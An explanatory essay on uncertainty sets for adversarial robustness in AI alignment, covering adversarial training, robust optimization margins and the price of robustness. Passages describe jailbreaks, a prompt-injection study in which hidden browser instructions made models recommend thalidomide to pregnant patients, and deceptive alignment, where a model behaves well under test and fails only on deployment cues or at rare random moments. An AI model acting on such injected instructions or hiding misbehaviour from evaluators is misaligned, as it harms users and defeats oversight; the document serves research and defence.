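# Choosing the uncertainty set for adversarial robustness in AI alignment

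## What a robustness target consists of

In machine learning, robustness is a trained system's ability to keep working acceptably on inputs that differ from the ones its developers expected. Adversarial robustness is that ability when someone chooses the inputs to make the system fail. A claim of either kind is definite only if it specifies a set of inputs. For example, an image classifier may withstand every small change to a photograph and still fail on a photograph of a foggy road. The set of inputs over which a guarantee has to hold is usually called the uncertainty set, or perturbation set. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, needs such sets too, and it is far from obvious which one it should use.

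### Average cases, worst cases and jailbreaks

Developers normally train a system for average-case performance, adjusting its parameters until the mean loss, a number that grows with the error, is low over a collection of examples. Worst-case performance is the result on the most damaging input in a set, and it can be terrible even when the average is excellent. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this for image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to a picture that would most increase a network's error, and found changes that people could hardly see but that made the network misclassify the picture. The same change could also cause a second network, trained on different data, to misclassify it. In a common illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network correctly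 labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an adversarial example, an altered copy that looks identical to the human eye.

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model fails and then train the model on them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to produce adversarial examples and used them as training data, which lowered one network's test error on a standard set of handwritten digits. Developers of language models now use the technique too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates it as effective against misuse, though with persistent robustness problems.

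Companies train the language models in their chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful content out of the model despite that training, often by wrapping the request in role-play or a hypothetical story. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes prompt injection as an attack in which the attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions when it should treat it as data. Refusing plain requests is weak evidence that a model will resist either attack. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore tests systems on both ordinary and adversarial prompts, using the same hazards and grading criteria, and calls the loss of safety between them the "Resilience Gap". Two systems with similar scores on ordinary prompts can have very different gaps.

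### Two ways to write the requirement

The standard formula for adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They proposed to settle first which attacks a model should resist, and only then to train it. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the distribution that examples come from, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. Ordinary training minimises the expected value of $L(\theta, x, y)$. Mądry and colleagues put a maximum inside the expectation:

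$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

In the formula's inner problem, an adversary picks, for each example, the input $x'$ in the set $U(x)$ that gives the largest loss. In the outer problem, the developer picks the parameters that minimize the average of these losses. Attacking a network means solving the inner problem, and adversarial training is an attempt to solve the outer one. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$ itself, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

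This min-max form takes the worst case within each $U(x)$ but still averages over the examples, so a model that is safe around 999 patients and disastrous around one can score well. Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, starting from many random points. The resulting losses clustered closely, which led them to conjecture that no attacker relying on the same kind of gradient information would do much better. The experiments are good evidence for this conjecture but don't prove it.

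The other standard form drops the average. Write $M(x)$ for the model's output and let $C$ equal 1 when an output counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The requirement is

$$C(x, M(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in U.$$

A single counterexample refutes a claim that a model never behaves in a given way. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets up a problem of this type, in which an engineering assistant must never suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm, and $C$ is a detector for such actions.

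The forms differ in how large an uncertainty set they allow. In the min-max formula, the label $y$ stays fixed while the input varies, so every $x'$ in $U(x)$ must have the same correct answer as $x$. If $U(x)$ contained all possible images, the network would have to label every image a panda for one training example and a dog for the next. The requirement that no input meets the failure condition avoids this conflict even when the set contains every input, provided that $C$ can evaluate any output the model might produce.

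### Set, failure condition and strength

A robustness target has three parts: an uncertainty set, a failure condition and a required strength of guarantee. One example is the claim that an assistant that answers questions about medicines never recommends thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a patient who has said she is pregnant. The uncertainty set is every conversation in which such a patient types her own messages. The failure condition is a recommendation of thalidomide. The word "never" means the guarantee must hold with certainty.

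A wider set also includes messages that somebody has tampered with on the way to the model. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) compared the two sets on three leading models of the time: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the patient's words reached the model unaltered, none recommended thalidomide in any of five runs. When simulated malicious code in the browser added hidden instructions to the first message, two of the models recommended the drug in all five runs and the third did so in four. The two tests used the same models and failure condition and differed only in the set.

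Changing the failure condition also changes the claim. If the assistant fails whenever its advice depends on how anxiously the patient writes, the target requires only consistency, and an assistant that recommended thalidomide to everyone would meet it.

The strongest guarantee is certainty, which takes a proof or an exhaustive check. A probabilistic guarantee requires only that $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}[C(x, M(x)) = 1] \le \delta$, where $\delta$ might be one in a million. This guarantee depends on the distribution $D$, and a conversation that is rare under $D$ may be easy for an attacker to write. Often the claim is only that nobody has found a failure in the part of the set that was tested. The clean control runs of Lee and colleagues are an example. Five runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 45%.

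More tests do not help much if they are the wrong tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### Relative and absolute failure conditions

A failure condition is relative if it compares outputs and is met when the answer changes but should have stayed the same. It is absolute if the output is unacceptable whatever the input was. The panda case is relative, since "dog" is a good label for some other picture. Instructions for making a nerve agent are an absolute failure.

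Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace much of the difficulty of securing language models to this difference in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog does not count as an attack on a classifier, so researchers required the altered image to look the same as the original, which they approximated by limiting attackers to a small numerical distance from it. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to. Because harmful output should never occur and any input might produce it, the natural uncertainty set has no bound.

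Relative failures matter outside image recognition too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone while keeping the clinical situation the same as far as possible. They asked physicians and five older language models whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual clinicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the tone was more colourful.

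A rewrite can accidentally alter the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. On these cases, the clinicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, the least accurate of the five on the original cases, fell by only 1.3. These figures probably understate the inconsistency, because answers that changed from wrong to right cancel out answers that changed from right to wrong.

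Meeting one type of condition does not guarantee meeting the other. An assistant that gives every patient the same dangerous advice has only absolute failures, while one that gives men and women different but tolerable advice has only relative ones. Some failures can be classed as either type. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, because the harmful intent is the same as in the plain request and the model should give the same refusal. This makes the target much easier to train for, since the model's response to the plain request can be used as the correct answer. But any fault in that response carries over, so a perfectly consistent model that complies with the plain request also complies with the jailbreak.

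An absolute condition needs a judge that can recognise harm without a reference answer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes how researchers first used string matching or human labellers and later moved mostly to language models as judges, which makes the results depend on the judge's quality. Rando and colleagues add that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless.

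A robustness target that judges a system only by outcomes may be impossible to meet, because some environments produce a disaster whatever the system does. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an event a catastrophe if people are unwilling to let it happen even once. But he counts a record of a system's behaviour as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that it should have been able to handle.

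### Where bad inputs come from

Some bad inputs arise by chance, as when an ordinary user phrases a question in a way that no tester thought of and the model fails. For these inputs, the probability of failure over expected use is a sensible measure, since nobody is trying to cause the failure.

A human attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make the model fail. An input that would appear once in a billion ordinary conversations can appear every day once someone finds it and posts it online. The attacker may also search harder than the developer did, which the Alignment Research Center lists as one of the gaps in adversarial training.

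The attacker can also be another AI system. In the training environments of *GPT-Red* (2026), one model tries to steer a conversation towards disallowed help, for instance from fixing software to writing malware. It earns a higher reward the closer the defending model's answer comes to a maximally harmful one, while the defender trains to lower that score. This is the min-max idea with a language model performing the inner maximization. The developers reject attacks in which the attacker supplies the harmful content and merely asks for a translation, and attacks that do not look like plausible user conversations. These two filters serve to keep the attacker from gaming its reward, but they also help define the failure condition and the uncertainty set.

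The hardest source to test for is a circumstance that the model recognises. A model with harmful aims might behave well whenever it detects signs of training, and act on its aims only when it finds signs of real use. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. The triggering input is whatever distinguishes deployment from the test, so no outsider has to craft it, and the tester may be unable to reproduce it.

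### Low stakes and high stakes

How much the choice of robustness target matters depends on how much harm a single failure does. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. When the inputs change in such a situation, the system does badly until retraining corrects it, and the total damage stays small.

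The formal version puts a limit on that damage. Let $B$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the delay, counted in decisions, before the system learns from a mistake, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to fall short of an aligned model by no more than the order of $Bk\sqrt{T}$. With $k = 1$ and a million decisions, and leaving out the constant, this allows a loss equal to a thousand of the worst possible mistakes. That is one per thousand decisions, and the proportion keeps falling as $T$ grows. If the worst mistake is a confusing reminder about vitamins, the bound is reassuring. If it is thalidomide in pregnancy, the bound tolerates a thousand such cases. (The mathematical guarantee holds for convex losses, which neural networks do not have; Christiano expects something similar for them on heuristic grounds.)

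In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can be catastrophic, and retraining afterwards is too late. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes such a setting using a measure of average performance on the task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid. Good average performance cannot make up for a catastrophe. Even a low failure rate may not be enough, because a deployed system is used many times. If each use independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%.

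"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used injuries in fiction as a harmless substitute for catastrophe. One model continued stories by a sentence, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which a character was injured. Even before adversarial training, the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injurious examples in ordinary story text. Yet contractors with a tool that suggested word substitutions needed an average of 13 minutes to write an example that fooled it. Adversarial training raised that average to 26 minutes, while the number of misses on ordinary text barely changed, at 2 or 3.

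The lead author, Daniel Ziegler, said in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the two measurements loosely match two strategies a deceptively aligned system could use. It could wait to fail until it saw a striking sign that it was in real use, and the search for adversarial examples tries to imitate such a sign. Or it could fail at random, so rarely that training would probably never catch it but a failure would eventually occur in wide deployment. A target that covers only one of these strategies doesn't protect against the other.

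### The candidate sets

Five kinds of set recur in work on robustness:

- A norm ball contains all inputs within a fixed numerical distance of a given one, such as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount.
- A set of semantic edits contains the rewordings or alterations that keep an input's meaning, whatever their numerical size.
- An attacker budget limits the set to what somebody can find with a certain number of queries or a certain amount of computation, time, money or knowledge; the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for example, puts the success of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten attempts.
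- An ambiguity set contains probability distributions close to the expected one, and the guarantee limits the failure rate under each of them.
- The largest set contains every input the system could receive, and it is the one that Christiano's idealised training procedure searches for catastrophes before each use.

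## How robust optimization chooses uncertainty sets

Robust optimization is the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that stay acceptable for every value the data may take within a chosen set. People in the field have been choosing such sets since the 1970s, mostly for problems far simpler than a language model. Because these problems are simple, researchers can calculate how much protection each set gives and how large a safety margin it requires.

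### A constraint with uncertain coefficients

Take a mill that mixes animal feed from $n$ ingredients and may let at most $b$ milligrams of a toxin into each batch. It uses $w_j$ kilograms of ingredient $j$, which contains about $a_j$ milligrams of the toxin per kilogram. The limit is then a linear constraint:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j w_j \le b.$$

The cheapest recipe that meets the limit often uses the whole allowance. But the $a_j$ are laboratory estimates, and if a few are slightly too low, the batch exceeds the limit.

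A solution that is optimal for the stated coefficients can badly violate the constraints if those coefficients are slightly wrong. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, describes a test on 90 linear problems from NETLIB, a standard collection drawn mostly from real applications. In 13 of them, random errors of 0.01% in the coefficients made the original solution violate some constraint by more than 50%. For one constraint in a problem called PILOT4, errors of up to 0.1% in the coefficients caused a worst-case violation of 450% of the limit. Random errors of the same size broke the constraint half the time, and the average violation was 125%.

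To protect the recipe, write the true coefficient as $a_j + d_j u_j$, where $d_j$ is the largest plausible error and $u_j$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The robust version of the constraint is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (a_j + d_j u_j)\, w_j \le b \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty set. Let $s_j = d_j w_j$ be the most that ingredient $j$ can add to the expected amount of toxin. Only the worst $u$ in the set matters, so the requirement becomes

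$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j w_j + \max_{u \in U} \sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j u_j \le b.$$

The second term is a safety margin, which the mill has to subtract from its allowance. Choosing an uncertainty set therefore means choosing a rule for calculating that margin.

### Three sets and their margins

The oldest rule comes from Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973), which replaces the fixed numbers in a linear problem with convex sets of possible values and accepts only solutions that work for all of those values. If each coefficient has its own interval, the set is a box, $|u_j| \le 1$ for every $j$, and the margin is $\sum_j s_j$. The mill then prepares for a batch in which every ingredient is as toxic as it can be.

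An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, where many coefficients take extreme values together. In terms of $u$, it is the ball $\sum_j u_j^2 \le \Omega^2$, and scaling each $u_j$ by its error size $d_j$ turns this ball into an ellipsoid of coefficients. Its margin is $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}$. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) made this set the basis of a general theory that also covers problems with quadratic and matrix constraints.

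Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the budgeted set in 2004. It keeps the box but adds a limit on the total deviation, $\sum_j |u_j| \le \Gamma$. If $\Gamma$ is a whole number, the worst case has $\Gamma$ coefficients at their extremes and the rest at their estimates, so the margin is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest $s_j$. For $\Gamma = 2.5$, the margin is the sum of the two largest plus half of the third largest. With $\Gamma = 0$ there is no protection, and with $\Gamma = n$ the set is the full box.

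### Calibrating the margin to a probability

Suppose there are 100 ingredients and each can add at most 1 milligram, so that every $s_j$ equals 1. The box then requires a margin of 100 milligrams. Justifying a smaller margin requires some knowledge of how the errors behave. If they are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel out, and a total near 100 milligrams is extremely unlikely.

The mill might then accept a violation in at most a share $\delta$ of batches, say 1%. A requirement of this kind is a chance constraint:

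$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n} (a_j + d_j u_j)\, w_j > b\Big] \le \delta.$$

Working with the chance constraint directly is usually impractical. Nemirovski explains that computing the probability is NP-hard even when the errors are independent and spread evenly over their intervals, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Estimating the probability by simulation takes on the order of $1/\delta$ samples or more. The recipes that satisfy the constraint also tend to form a non-convex region, which makes the cheapest one hard to find. Researchers therefore look for a set $U$ such that any recipe safe throughout $U$ also meets the chance constraint.

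For the ball, the calculation is short. Write $S = \sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}$ and let $m$ be the margin. The total error $E = \sum_j s_j u_j$ exceeds $m$ only when $e^{\lambda(E - m)}$ exceeds 1, for any positive $\lambda$, so the probability of a violation is at most the expected value of that exponential. An independent error with mean zero contributes a factor of at most $e^{\lambda^2 s_j^2/2}$. Multiplying the factors gives

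$$\mathbb{P}[E > m] \le e^{-\lambda m + \lambda^2 S^2/2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = m/S^2$, where it equals $e^{-m^2/(2S^2)}$. The ball's margin is $m = \Omega S$, so the bound is $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$. Setting the radius to $\Omega = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ makes this bound equal $\delta$. For $\delta = 1\%$, $\Omega$ is about 3.03. With 100 ingredients, $S$ is 10 and the margin is about 30.

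Bertsimas and Sim also assumed that errors are symmetric, as likely to be too high as too low by the same amount. For large $n$, their bound on the probability of a violation is close to $1 - \Phi\big((\Gamma - 1)/\sqrt{n}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting this to 1% gives $\Gamma \approx 1 + 2.33\sqrt{n}$, or 24.3 for 100 ingredients. The table compares the margins for a 1% violation probability when each coefficient can add at most 1, which makes the margin of the budgeted set equal to $\Gamma$.

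| Uncertain coefficients | Box | Ball | Budgeted set ($\Gamma$) | $\Gamma$ as a share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With five coefficients, the margin can't be reduced below the box's. If each error is equally likely to be −1 or 1, all five are at their worst in one batch out of 32, which is more than the allowed 1%. The ball requires an even larger margin than the box because it extends beyond the box's faces. Nemirovski avoids this by using only the part of the ball that lies inside the box. With 2,000 coefficients, however, the budgeted set requires only about a twentieth of the box's margin.

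The difference between 30.3 and 24.3 comes from a sharper calculation and the extra assumption of symmetry, not from the sets' shapes. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) also gives a simpler bound for the budgeted set, $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$, under which that set needs 30.3 as well. For 100 coin flips, the smallest margin that keeps violations to 1% is 24, so 24.3 is nearly exact, while a margin of 30.3 would fail in only about 0.09% of batches. If the errors were spread evenly between −1 and 1, a margin of about 13.4 would be enough.

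A guarantee that holds for many distributions will usually be too cautious for the actual one. Nemirovski shows this with an investor who chooses among 199 risky assets and a bank deposit that pays 5%. An investor who protects against every outcome in the box puts all the money in the bank. If the investor instead uses the part of the ball that lies inside the box, and accepts a 0.5% risk of earning less than the guaranteed profit, that profit is 12%. When Nemirovski simulated the result, with each return at either its lowest or its highest value, the actual risk was about a tenth of the permitted level. Shrinking the ball's radius from 3.255 to 2.589 raised the profit to 14.7%, with a simulated risk of 0.47%. But the 14.7% depends on the distribution he simulated, whereas the 12% holds for any independent returns with the stated ranges and averages.

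These smaller margins all depend on the errors being independent. If the 100 ingredients come from one wet harvest, their errors may all be in the same direction. In the extreme case, a single coin flip decides every error, so the total error is 100 in half of all batches, and margins of 24.3 and 30.3 both fail in those batches.

### Why the set need not contain the true value

An uncertainty set can give 99% protection without containing the true data 99% of the time. When the $u_j$ are coin flips, each is either −1 or 1, so the vector $u$ always has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and never lies in the ball of radius 3.03. Yet a recipe that is safe throughout the ball is safe in at least 99% of batches.

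This works because the constraint fails only if the errors add up in one particular direction, and nearly all the points outside the ball lie in other directions. As Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2013) point out in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, the probability that the data fall inside the set therefore usually underestimates the probability that the constraint holds.

Gorissen and colleagues warn practitioners about the mistake of choosing a set by its coverage, the probability that it contains the true value. Their example has ten independent errors, each with a standard normal distribution, and a constraint that has to hold with a probability of only 50%. The squared length of the error vector follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose median is 9.34. A ball that contains the vector half the time thus has a radius of $\sqrt{9.34} \approx 3.06$. But what matters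 for the constraint is a weighted sum of the errors, which is a single normal variable, and it exceeds 3.06 standard deviations with a probability of only about 0.1%. Someone who asked for 50% gets 99.9%. The correct radius is zero, since an error with a symmetric distribution around zero falls on the harmless side half the time anyway. (The guide prints 9.3 as the radius, apparently the chi-squared value without its square root, and so arrives at a violation probability of about $7 \times 10^{-21}$.)

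The mistake still inflates the margin at more realistic targets. For 95% protection with ten normal errors, coverage requires a radius of 4.28, but 1.64 is enough for the constraint. With 100 errors, the radius required for coverage rises to 11.2 while 1.64 is still enough for the constraint, so the margin is nearly seven times as large as necessary.

Sometimes the set does need to cover most of the expected inputs, though. The small ball protects one constraint at a time, so a mill with limits on 50 toxins has to divide its 1% allowed chance of failure among them. More importantly, using a smaller set depends on knowing the shape of the failure region. Bertsimas and colleagues assume that the constraint function is concave in the uncertain data, so the failing values form a single convex region that a plane can separate from the set. The failures of a neural network are not known to have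 this shape. They may lie in many small pockets in any direction, so safety inside a small set implies nothing about the inputs outside it. If a model is safe on every input in a set that contains 99% of expected inputs, it is safe on at least 99% of them wherever the failures lie, whereas the ball of radius 3.03 would give no such guarantee.

### Sets built from data

The radius formulas assume that somebody knows the errors to be independent, bounded and centred on zero. With past measurements, one can check such assumptions or do without some of them. Bertsimas and colleagues use statistical tests for this purpose:

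1. Choose a test of whether a sample came from a given distribution, and collect all distributions that the test would not reject. If the test wrongly rejects the true distribution with a probability of at most $\alpha$, the collection contains the true one with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$. (A collection like this is an ambiguity set.)
2. For each direction in which errors could add up, find a total that they exceed with a probability of at most $\delta$ under every distribution in the collection.
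3. Construct the convex set whose farthest extent in each direction equals that total.

With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the sample is representative enough for the set to be valid, and a valid set keeps the probability of a violation below $\delta$. The choice of test depends on what is known about the data. The chi-squared test works if the data can take only a known, finite list of values, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions, works if the components are independent.

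The researchers illustrate the method with data that can take only eight values, the corners of an octagon. Without any measurements, the smallest set with a guarantee is the whole octagon. As measurements accumulate, the set shrinks towards a much smaller region around the more likely values. A simpler method requires the constraint to hold at every data point collected so far. Its set grows with more data and becomes the full octagon once the sample includes all eight corners, as it eventually does.

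*Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) uses another statistical method, conformal prediction, which assumes nothing about the form of the distribution. The version that needs less computation fits a prediction model to part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 95%, the 95th smallest error becomes the radius of the set around the next prediction. If the data are vectors, Johnstone and Cox measure the error by the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the components, and the set becomes an ellipsoid. It contains the next true value with a probability of at least 95%, even if the sample is small.

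That guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that the cases would be just as probable in any other order. It fails if conditions change after calibration, or if someone picks the next case because the earlier ones make it look unlikely. A conformal set also guarantees coverage, so it tends to be larger than necessary for a single linear constraint. However, one would want coverage for a system whose failures have no known shape.

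### Sets that a computer can handle

Bertsimas and colleagues require an uncertainty set to provide a probabilistic guarantee and to yield a robust problem that a computer can solve in reasonable time. The second requirement, tractability, rules out many sets that would fit the data better.

The difficulty is that the robust constraint has to hold for infinitely many values of $u$. For the box the worst value is obvious, and for the ball there is the square-root formula, which turns a linear problem into a conic quadratic one. That is somewhat harder but still routine. The budgeted set allows a neat replacement. Introduce extra variables $p$ and $q_1, \dots, q_n$, none of them negative, and require

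$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j w_j + \Gamma p + \sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j \le b, \qquad p + q_j \ge d_j w_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

Any such $p$ and $q_j$ give a valid upper limit on the margin, because in the worst case

$$\sum_j s_j u_j \le \sum_j (p + q_j)\, u_j \le \Gamma p + \sum_j q_j.$$

By linear programming theory, the best choice equals the margin exactly, so the infinite list of requirements reduces to $n + 1$ linear ones, with $n + 1$ additional variables. According to Gorissen and colleagues, the ball cut off at the box gives better solutions than the budgeted set for the same violation probability, when both use the simple bounds. People still choose the budgeted set because it keeps their problem linear.

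Sets that fit the data more tightly can be much harder to compute with. *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (Li, Yorke-Smith and Keviczky, 2025) considers sets made of several pieces, which follow irregular data more closely than one box or ellipsoid. If the uncertainty at each time step needs $K$ pieces and a controller plans $N$ steps ahead, the combined set has $K^N$ pieces. Planning a building's heating for 12 hours in half-hour steps, with three pieces per step, gives about 280 billion, and the usual algorithm solves a separate problem for each of them in every round. Li and colleagues replace these with a single problem in which yes-or-no variables select the pieces. Leaving out the gaps between the pieces does not loosen a plain linear constraint, because Nemirovski proves that protection against a set always extends to its convex hull, which fills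 in the gaps.

If no convenient reformulation exists, Gorissen and colleagues recommend a method they call the adversarial approach. It finds the best decision for a few scenarios, then searches the uncertainty set for a scenario in which that decision fails. It adds this scenario to the list and solves the problem again, repeating until the search finds no more failures. Adversarial training follows the same loop. In a linear problem, the search for the worst scenario is often exact, so finding no failure proves that the decision is robust, but with a neural network it may only mean that the attack was too weak.

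### Who answers for data outside the set

Robust optimization assumes that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences of a decision, in Nemirovski's words, "when, and only when" the actual data lie in the chosen set. No constraint violation, however small, is tolerable for data in the set, and the method provides no guarantee for data outside it. Nemirovski counts this among the strongest assumptions of the theory and says that it does not hold automatically.

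He also sees an advantage in it, which is that the safety factor is simple. An engineer can state that a structure will survive if the loads stay within 15% of their expected values, and that it may collapse at 15.1%. Anyone worried by that can ask for a set of 30%, much as civil engineers make a beam 1.2 or 1.5 times as thick as their calculations require. A probabilistic model has no such simple safety factor, because the probabilities add up to one, so making some events more likely makes others less likely. Nemirovski's lectures also cover a softer version, the globalized robust counterpart, in which the constraint may fail outside the set, but only by an amount proportional to the distance from it. This would suit a system that should get worse gradually rather than break all at once.

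Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on where the data come from. If the errors arise naturally and are independent, the mill leaves at most 1% of batches unprotected. But an attacker who can tamper with all 100 ingredients will set every $u_j$ to 1. The total is then 100, so margins of 24.3 and 30.3 fail every time and only the box protects the mill.

The budgeted set also has an interpretation that doesn't involve probability. With $\Gamma = 24.3$, it protects the mill from anyone who can tamper with at most 24 ingredients, whichever ones they choose and however they coordinate the changes. Under this interpretation, the 1% calculation is irrelevant, and $\Gamma$ has to be based on evidence about how many ingredients an attacker can reach.

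## The price of robustness and when it is low

A safety margin uses up resources that would otherwise improve the result. Bertsimas and Sim, who proposed the budgeted set, call the resulting trade-off between protection and performance the price of robustness. To measure it, let $V_0$ be the best value of the objective when every coefficient equals its estimate. Let $V_\Gamma$ be the best value among decisions that stay within the limits for every point of the budgeted set, where the total deviation is at most $\Gamma$. If the aim is to maximize the objective, the price is

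$$\frac{V_0 - V_\Gamma}{V_0}.$$

Bertsimas and Sim measured this trade-off in three problems, with very different results.

### A low price and a higher one

"The Price of Robustness" first considers a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose from 200 items to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. The estimated weights lie between 20 and 29, and each may be wrong by up to 10%. Without protection, the best selection is worth 5,592. A selection that stays within the limit even if every item is 10% too heavy is worth 5,283, or 5.5% less. If the selection only has to stay within the limit when about 37 of its items are 10% too heavy ($\Gamma = 36.8$), it is worth 5,506, or 1.54% less than without protection, and the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57%.

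Full protection reduces the value here by less than the size of the errors suggests. It cuts the usable capacity from 4,000 to 4,000/1.1, or about 3,636, a loss of 9.1%. The value falls by a smaller percentage because the items left out are worth the least for their weight. The lost capacity would have added about 0.85 of value per unit of weight, compared with an average of 1.40. The price of robustness therefore depends on both the size of the margin and what else the margin could have been used for.

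The step from 5.5% down to 1.54% comes from the number of items. Suppose a constraint adds up $n$ quantities of about the same size $a$, each with an error of at most $d$. The box's margin is always a share $d/a$ of the total. For independent, symmetric errors, the budgeted set's 1% margin of about $2.33\,d\sqrt{n}$ is a share of only

$$\frac{2.33\,d\sqrt{n}}{na} = \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{d}{a}.$$

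With errors of 10%, this share is 2.3% for 100 quantities and 0.23% for 10,000.

Weakening the guarantee does little to improve the objective in a problem like PILOT4, the linear problem in which tiny errors caused a violation of 450%, because each constraint has few uncertain coefficients. Bertsimas and Sim found that protection worsened PILOT4's objective by about 7% even when the guarantee was weak. If a constraint has five errors that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, limiting violations to 10% of cases still requires a margin of 3, which is 60% of the box's margin. With 2,000 such errors, about 3% of the box's margin is enough.

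### A sudden change of portfolio

In the third problem, an investor divides money among 150 stocks. The expected return rises from just over 15% for the safest stock to 20% for the riskiest, and the largest possible deviation from it rises from 2.4 to 29 percentage points. The investor maximizes the portfolio's expected return minus the largest reduction possible if the returns of $\Gamma$ stocks fall to their lowest values.

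With $\Gamma = 0$, the investor puts all the money into the riskiest stock. As $\Gamma$ grows, the investor spreads it over more stocks, and from about 17 onwards holds all 150, with less money in the riskier ones. Each stock can then reduce the portfolio's return by about 0.10 percentage points. The expected return is 16.8%, so the guaranteed return is roughly $16.8 - 0.10\,\Gamma$. The safest stock alone guarantees 12.7% for every $\Gamma \geq 1$, because only one stock can fall. The two guarantees are equal near $\Gamma = 40$, and just past that point the best solution switches from 150 stocks to one.

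For an investor whose stocks move independently, switching from the diversified portfolio to the single stock is a bad choice. The expected return drops from 16.8% to 15.0%, and if each return is equally likely to be at its highest or lowest value, the standard deviation almost doubles, from 1.3 to 2.4 points. But if every stock fell to its lowest value together, the diversified portfolio would earn 1.4% and the single stock 12.7%. Asking for a little more protection can therefore lead to a completely different portfolio, which is an improvement only if the errors can coincide.

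All these prices assume that the estimates are right. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, tested slightly wrong estimates, using 300 past monthly returns on ten assets to compare three robust methods with an exact one that minimized the probability of a loss. On the original data, the exact method did best, but its loss probability was at most 2–3 percentage points lower, and in several cases almost the same. They then changed each return figure at random by up to 2%. After this change, at least one robust method always beat the exact solution, which shows that the price of robustness can be negative when the estimates are poor. The budgeted set, which had been the most cautious on the original data, was hardly affected. This was a single random trial, though they describe the result as typical.

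### When an adversary chooses the errors

The low price of robustness at moderate $\Gamma$ depends on the errors being independent, so that they cancel out. According to Gorissen and colleagues, if one knows only the range of each error, the box is the only set that gives any guarantee about the probability of a violation.

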